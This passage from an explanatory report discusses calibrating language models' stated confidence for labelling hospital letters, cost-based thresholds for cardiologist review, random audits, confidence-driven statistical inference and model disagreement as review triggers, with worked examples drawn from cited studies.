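Calibration learned on one subject carries over only partly to others. Training Llama on HotpotQA with ConfTuner reduced its ECE from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia and from 0.377 to 0.196 on questions about common misconceptions, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. Training it on school mathematics instead gave an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.041 after training on HotpotQA itself. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets, where its confidence in competing answers also often added up to more than 100%. A hospital should therefore train on its own letters and still test each kind of letter separately.

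Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence can make its answers less accurate. ConfTuner changed accuracy by less than three points in most tests, but on the questions with unstated steps, accuracy fell by 5.7 points for Ministral and 4.4 for Llama. Damani and colleagues saw a larger loss when they trained a model to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Calibration on other subjects improved, as ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation step and 47.8% before any training. The model had probably lost some of its earlier knowledge.

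The training documents also have to include enough that the model gets wrong. If it labels 97% of clear letters correctly, it will make only about 60 errors to learn from in 2,000 of them. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, address this by impairing a copy of the model so that it becomes unsure of easy questions. They then train a small classifier to recognise uncertainty in the copy's internal activity and apply it to the original model. This improved calibration on hard questions, but they didn't test stated confidence. A hospital could more simply oversample difficult letters and weight the training loss so that the model doesn't learn an inflated error rate.

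### Training or recalibration?

Recalibration should come before training because it needs far fewer labels and can't harm the model's answers. A few hundred labelled letters may be enough, while the training methods here used between 2,000 and 50,000 examples. Switching to a stronger model would also mean repeating the training and all the accuracy tests, whereas recalibration would only require fitting a new map from stated to calibrated confidence.

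Training is worth considering when stated confidence fails to separate right labels from wrong ones, since rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't fix that. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli et al., 2026), Platt scaling lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions from 0.046 to 0.013, but left a measure of how well the scores rank answers for acceptance unchanged at 0.523.

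The hospital can check this separately for each kind of letter. If AUROC on incomplete letters is 0.75 and the only problem is that stated confidence is too high, a recalibration map is enough. If AUROC is 0.52, the team could first try token probabilities or a small classifier, which leave the labelling model unchanged. If those fail and the team can collect about 2,000 more labels, training with the Brier score is a reasonable next step. Having one cardiologist read each of 2,000 letters takes no more expert time than having five read each of 400. The team should keep a separate test set with several readings per letter. If the trained model's stated confidence is still off, the team should fit a final recalibration map to it.

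## Using confidence to decide what experts review

A hospital with a usable confidence score still has to choose the cut-off below which a cardiologist reads the letter. If q is the chance that the model's label is right, accepting the label costs (1 − q) times the cost of an error, on average. Review is worthwhile when that is more than the review costs:

(1 − q) · cost of error > cost of review

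q < 1 − cost of review ÷ cost of error

If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 1 − 5 ÷ 50 = 90%. Accepting a label with a 95% chance of being right costs 2.50 on average, half as much as a review. Accepting one with an 80% chance costs 10 on average, twice as much as a review.

The threshold can differ between labels. If missing a case of heart failure costs 200 and wrongly recording one costs 20, the hospital should accept "no" only above 97.5% confidence but can accept "yes" above 75%. The first reviewer can also be a stronger model, as in Burleigh's cascade for maths scoring and the cascade that forwarded Jev's uncertain items. The team would then use that model's price in the formula and allow for the errors that remain after its review.

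### How overconfidence defeats the threshold

The formula requires the model's actual chance of being right, not its stated confidence. Of the 200 random letters from the archive, the model stated 95% confidence on 150 and was right on 80% of those. A 90% threshold on stated confidence accepts all 150, although accepting each one costs 10 on average and reviewing it costs 5.

| Policy | Letters reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
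|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Review if stated confidence is below 90% | 50 | 30 | 1,750 |
| Review everything | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

Recalibration turns the stated 95%, 70% and 40% into 80%, 65% and 40%, all below the threshold, so the cardiologist reads every letter. This avoids the loss but saves no work, because the score doesn't identify any group of letters that is safe to accept. Suppose a better signal, perhaps the kind of letter combined with token probability, divided the 150 into 100 letters with 4 errors and 50 letters with 26. The hospital could then accept the 100 and review the 50, for a total cost of 700.

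### When review doesn't remove the error

The formula also assumes that the reviewer always gets the label right. If review leaves an error on a share e of letters, its real cost is the price of the review plus e times the cost of an error:

q < 1 − e − cost of review ÷ cost of error

With e at 5%, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%.

The assumption fails badly where experts disagree. Suppose 60% of cardiologists would record "no" for a hedged letter, and "correct" means matching a randomly drawn cardiologist. The model's "no" is then correct 60% of the time. If one cardiologist reviews the letter and their label replaces the model's, the new label is correct only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so the hospital has paid 5 for a slightly worse label. Low confidence is still useful on such a letter, but a single expert review is the wrong response to it.

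### Random audits of accepted letters

Of the model's 50 errors on the 200 letters, 30 had a stated confidence of 95%. A cardiologist who reads only the letters below 90% would miss these 30 errors and find no sign of them in the letters reviewed. The threshold would still seem effective, because the cardiologist would correct 20 labels out of 50.

The remedy is to have a cardiologist label a random sample of accepted letters without seeing the model's answers. Thirty letters are enough to detect a gross failure. If 20% of accepted labels were wrong, the cardiologist would find about six errors, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.1%. If the cardiologist finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, the most that a 90% threshold allows.

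Confirming that a moderate error rate is acceptable requires auditing more letters. Six errors in 100 audited letters give a 95% interval of 3% to 13%, which includes rates above the limit. Eighteen errors in 300 letters give a narrower interval of 4% to 9%. The team can audit extra letters of the kinds it distrusts, such as those that mention a missing attachment, provided every accepted letter has some chance of selection and the team weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The audits should continue after launch because the mix of letters may change.

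### Dropping uncertain sentences: the central-bank case

Researchers who need only a statistic sometimes discard uncertain items instead of reviewing them, as the study of trial reports did when it analysed only high-confidence judgements. Wang and colleagues show what this can do to a result. GPT-5 nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates. The scale ran from 0 (dovish, favouring looser policy) to 100 (hawkish, favouring tighter policy). The stance for each of 37 sets of minutes from 2018 to 2020 was:

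stance = (hawkish sentences − dovish sentences) ÷ all sentences

The researchers then estimated how strongly the stance rose with changes in consumer prices.

| Labels used | Coefficient | t-statistic | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all sentences | 0.0855 | 9.06 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 7.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 nano, confidence above 90 only | 0.0261 | 4.79 | 0.40 |

Keeping only the confident sentences lowered the estimate from 0.0477 to 0.0261, further from the estimate based on human labels. The drop is probably not noise, since the t-statistics imply standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.005. But most of the shortfall against the human labels existed before any filtering.

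Wang and colleagues blame miscalibrated confidence for the second drop. Their design can't establish this, because they filtered the model's labels but not the human ones. The coefficient could shrink even if every label were correct and the confidence perfectly calibrated. For example, correctly labelled minutes with 30 hawkish, 10 dovish and 60 neutral sentences have a stance of 0.20. If the model is less sure about sentences that take a side, the filter might leave 10 hawkish, 5 dovish and 45 neutral ones, which would lower the stance to (10 − 5) ÷ 60 = 0.08.

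Dropping sentences at random would make the stance noisier but leave it unchanged on average, so the harm must come from which sentences the filter removed, which errors it kept, or both. Recalibration would not necessarily help, because a correction that preserves the order of the scores would keep the same sentences if the researchers kept the same number. The confidence question was also a poor fit, because it was about whether the rating was within a set distance of the true value, while the stance depends only on whether a sentence is above or below 50.

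Calculating the human coefficient on only the sentences that survived the filter would separate the explanations. If it also fell, the selection of sentences would be the cause, and if it stayed near 0.0855, the cause would be errors in the surviving labels. Repeatedly deleting the same number of sentences at random would show how much of the change could be chance. The case is good evidence against filtering by confidence, but weak evidence about calibration.

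### Confidence-driven inference

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, take the opposite approach. Their method, confidence-driven inference, directs people to the uncertain texts and keeps every text in the estimate:

1. The model labels every text. In a second request, it states the probability that its label is right.
2. People label some of the texts. A small prediction model learns from these how large the language model's errors tend to be at each stated confidence.
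3. The method gives each text a chance π of human labelling, in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error, and scales these chances to fit the budget. It then draws texts at random with those chances.
4. The estimate combines the model's labels with weighted corrections from the human ones.

For an average, such as the share of letters that record heart failure, the formula is:

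estimate = (1 ÷ n) · Σ [λm + (h − λm) · s ÷ π]

Here m is the model's label and h is the human label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and s is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The method uses the value of λ that gives the least uncertain estimate.

Suppose the model labels 300 of 1,000 letters "yes", and λ is 1. Cardiologists read 80 of the 800 confident letters (π = 0.1) and 120 of the 200 uncertain ones (π = 0.6). Among the 80, they find 4 letters that the model wrongly labelled "no", which adds 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 to the estimated number of "yes" letters. Among the 120, they change 18 labels to "yes" and 6 to "no", a net increase of 12, which adds 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The estimate is (300 + 40 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 36%. If the hospital had corrected only the errors the cardiologists found, it would have reported 31.6%.

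The weights prevent poor confidence from biasing the estimate. A letter with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times if selected, so the corrections are right on average, whatever confidence the model stated. Poor confidence only makes the estimate less precise. But the corrections apply to the total, so errors in the records of unread letters remain. The method therefore suits a hospital that wants a statistic, but a hospital that will act on each label still needs the review threshold.

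Gligorić and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate five quantities from texts about politeness, global warming and political bias. Their method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than human labelling alone for the same precision. With 500 human labels, it was as precise as human labelling alone would have been with 650 to about 2,100. Its 90% confidence intervals contained the right value at least 91% of the time. Intervals based on GPT-4o's labels alone did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the quantity. The rate was 0% for the global-warming headlines, where GPT-4o agreed most with people but the estimated effect was in the wrong direction. When the researchers added noise to the confidence scores in the headlines task, the method still saved human labels, but fewer.

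### Later tests of the method

Sampling can still go wrong if the team uses stated confidence directly. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) set the chance of human labelling in proportion to 1 minus GPT-4o's stated confidence. A text at 99% is then 50 times less likely to reach a person than one at 50%, and if it does and GPT-4o's label is wrong, the correction gets a very large weight. The resulting intervals were often wider than those from random sampling. Their remedy combines confidence-based and random sampling, and moves closer to random sampling when confidence predicts error poorly. The combination was almost never worse than either method alone, which further supports auditing some confident letters at random.

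In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also guarantee every item a minimum chance of human review. Their intervals stay valid even if the team checks the results continually and stops once the intervals are narrow enough. Their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate people's preferences between chatbot answers with an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

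The largest independent test is less favourable. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 social-science labelling tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found an effect in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. How the researchers chose texts for human labelling made little difference, and with 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average.

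The two sets of results are compatible. Gligorić and colleagues measured the precision of five estimates, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions across thousands of hypotheses, many of them near the threshold for significance. Baumann and colleagues also excluded texts on which annotators disagreed, so their results provide little evidence about contested documents. A hospital should also calculate its estimate from the human labels alone, and use the combined estimate only if its interval is clearly narrower.

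### Disagreement between models as the trigger

A team can have several models label each letter and then have experts review the letters the models label differently, instead of asking one model how sure it is. This costs more, but it can expose an error that one model makes confidently, if another model doesn't make the same error.

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four models extract 22 facts from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. The models agreed unanimously on 910 of 1,994 items, but 129 of those answers (14.2%) differed from the expert reference. Many differed only in wording, and when reviewers accepted equivalent phrases, 43 of the 910 (4.7%) were still wrong. Unanimous answers would therefore meet the 90% threshold only if equivalent phrases count as matches, so a team has to decide what counts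 as a match before it chooses a trigger for expert review.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average, depending on how complex the fact was. By exact match, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for simple facts, 73.2% for moderately complex ones and 38.1% for complex questions of method, although the last figure comes from only 21 items. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, which suggests shared errors, though differences in label format explain part of the gap.

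The researchers estimated that accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agreed and fully reviewing the rest would save 59% of the work. This assumes a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review. Accepting only unanimous answers about simple facts would cover 26% of items, with an error rate of 3.4%. The study can't show how often models agree on an invented fact, which is the most important error for letters with a missing page, because the reference did not include "not reported" as an answer.

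*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between models to improve the codebook instead of individual labels. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks by maths tutors, using an early codebook with 29 labels and a "none" option. Two experts then labelled 120 of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained each choice. Another model used these explanations to rewrite the codebook. The researchers tested each version by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks with expert labels.

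| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Model's revision without expert help | 53.1% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% |
| Revision from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Revision from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |

The explanations took each expert less than three hours, but the same experts had already spent six months learning the task, so the study doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. It also had no comparison in which experts explained randomly chosen remarks, so the gain may come more from the explanations than from using the models' disagreement to select cases. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the study covered only two experts and one project. Even with the best codebook, the models were wrong on about a third of the remarks.

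None of these studies compared disagreement and stated confidence as triggers for review on the same documents. A hospital can do so with letters that experts have already labelled. It could use each trigger to select the same number of letters, say 50, and count the errors in each selection. If the two selections contain different errors, reviewing every letter that either trigger flags may be worth the experts' extra time.

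### What to do with a flagged letter

The reviewer should record both the label and why the letter was difficult, because some problems need a fix other than a corrected label.

If the letter is clear but the codebook doesn't say which label applies, the team should add a rule. If 40 letters a month raise the question of whether a suspicion counts as "yes", one rule could save 200 a month in reviews. Asking experts to label and explain a few such cases may work better than asking them to edit proposed rules, as He and colleagues found. After adding a rule, the team should rerun the model on every letter the rule affects, including those already accepted.

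If a letter is missing a page, such as the echocardiogram report, it should go to someone who can look for the page before a cardiologist reviews the letter. If that person finds the report, the model can label the complete letter. If nobody can find it, the label is "not stated", even if the cardiologist suspects a diagnosis.

If the wording is ambiguous or two letters conflict, the team should first apply any rule that settles it, or ask the doctor who wrote the letter. When neither helps, it should keep both readings and record how many experts chose each. Suppose 300 of 1,000 letters are "yes" for heart failure, 640 are "no" and 60 remain contested. The share with heart failure is then between 30% and 36%, depending on how the hospital counts the contested letters. If 40% of the experts' votes on those letters are "yes", counting by vote share gives 32.4%. Reporting the range as well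 shows readers how much the estimate depends on the contested letters.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that can be used when groups of experts read the same documents differently. It estimates a separate average for each group and collects more human labels from the groups whose answers the model predicts worst. A hospital could use this method to report how cardiologists and family doctors each read the contested letters.
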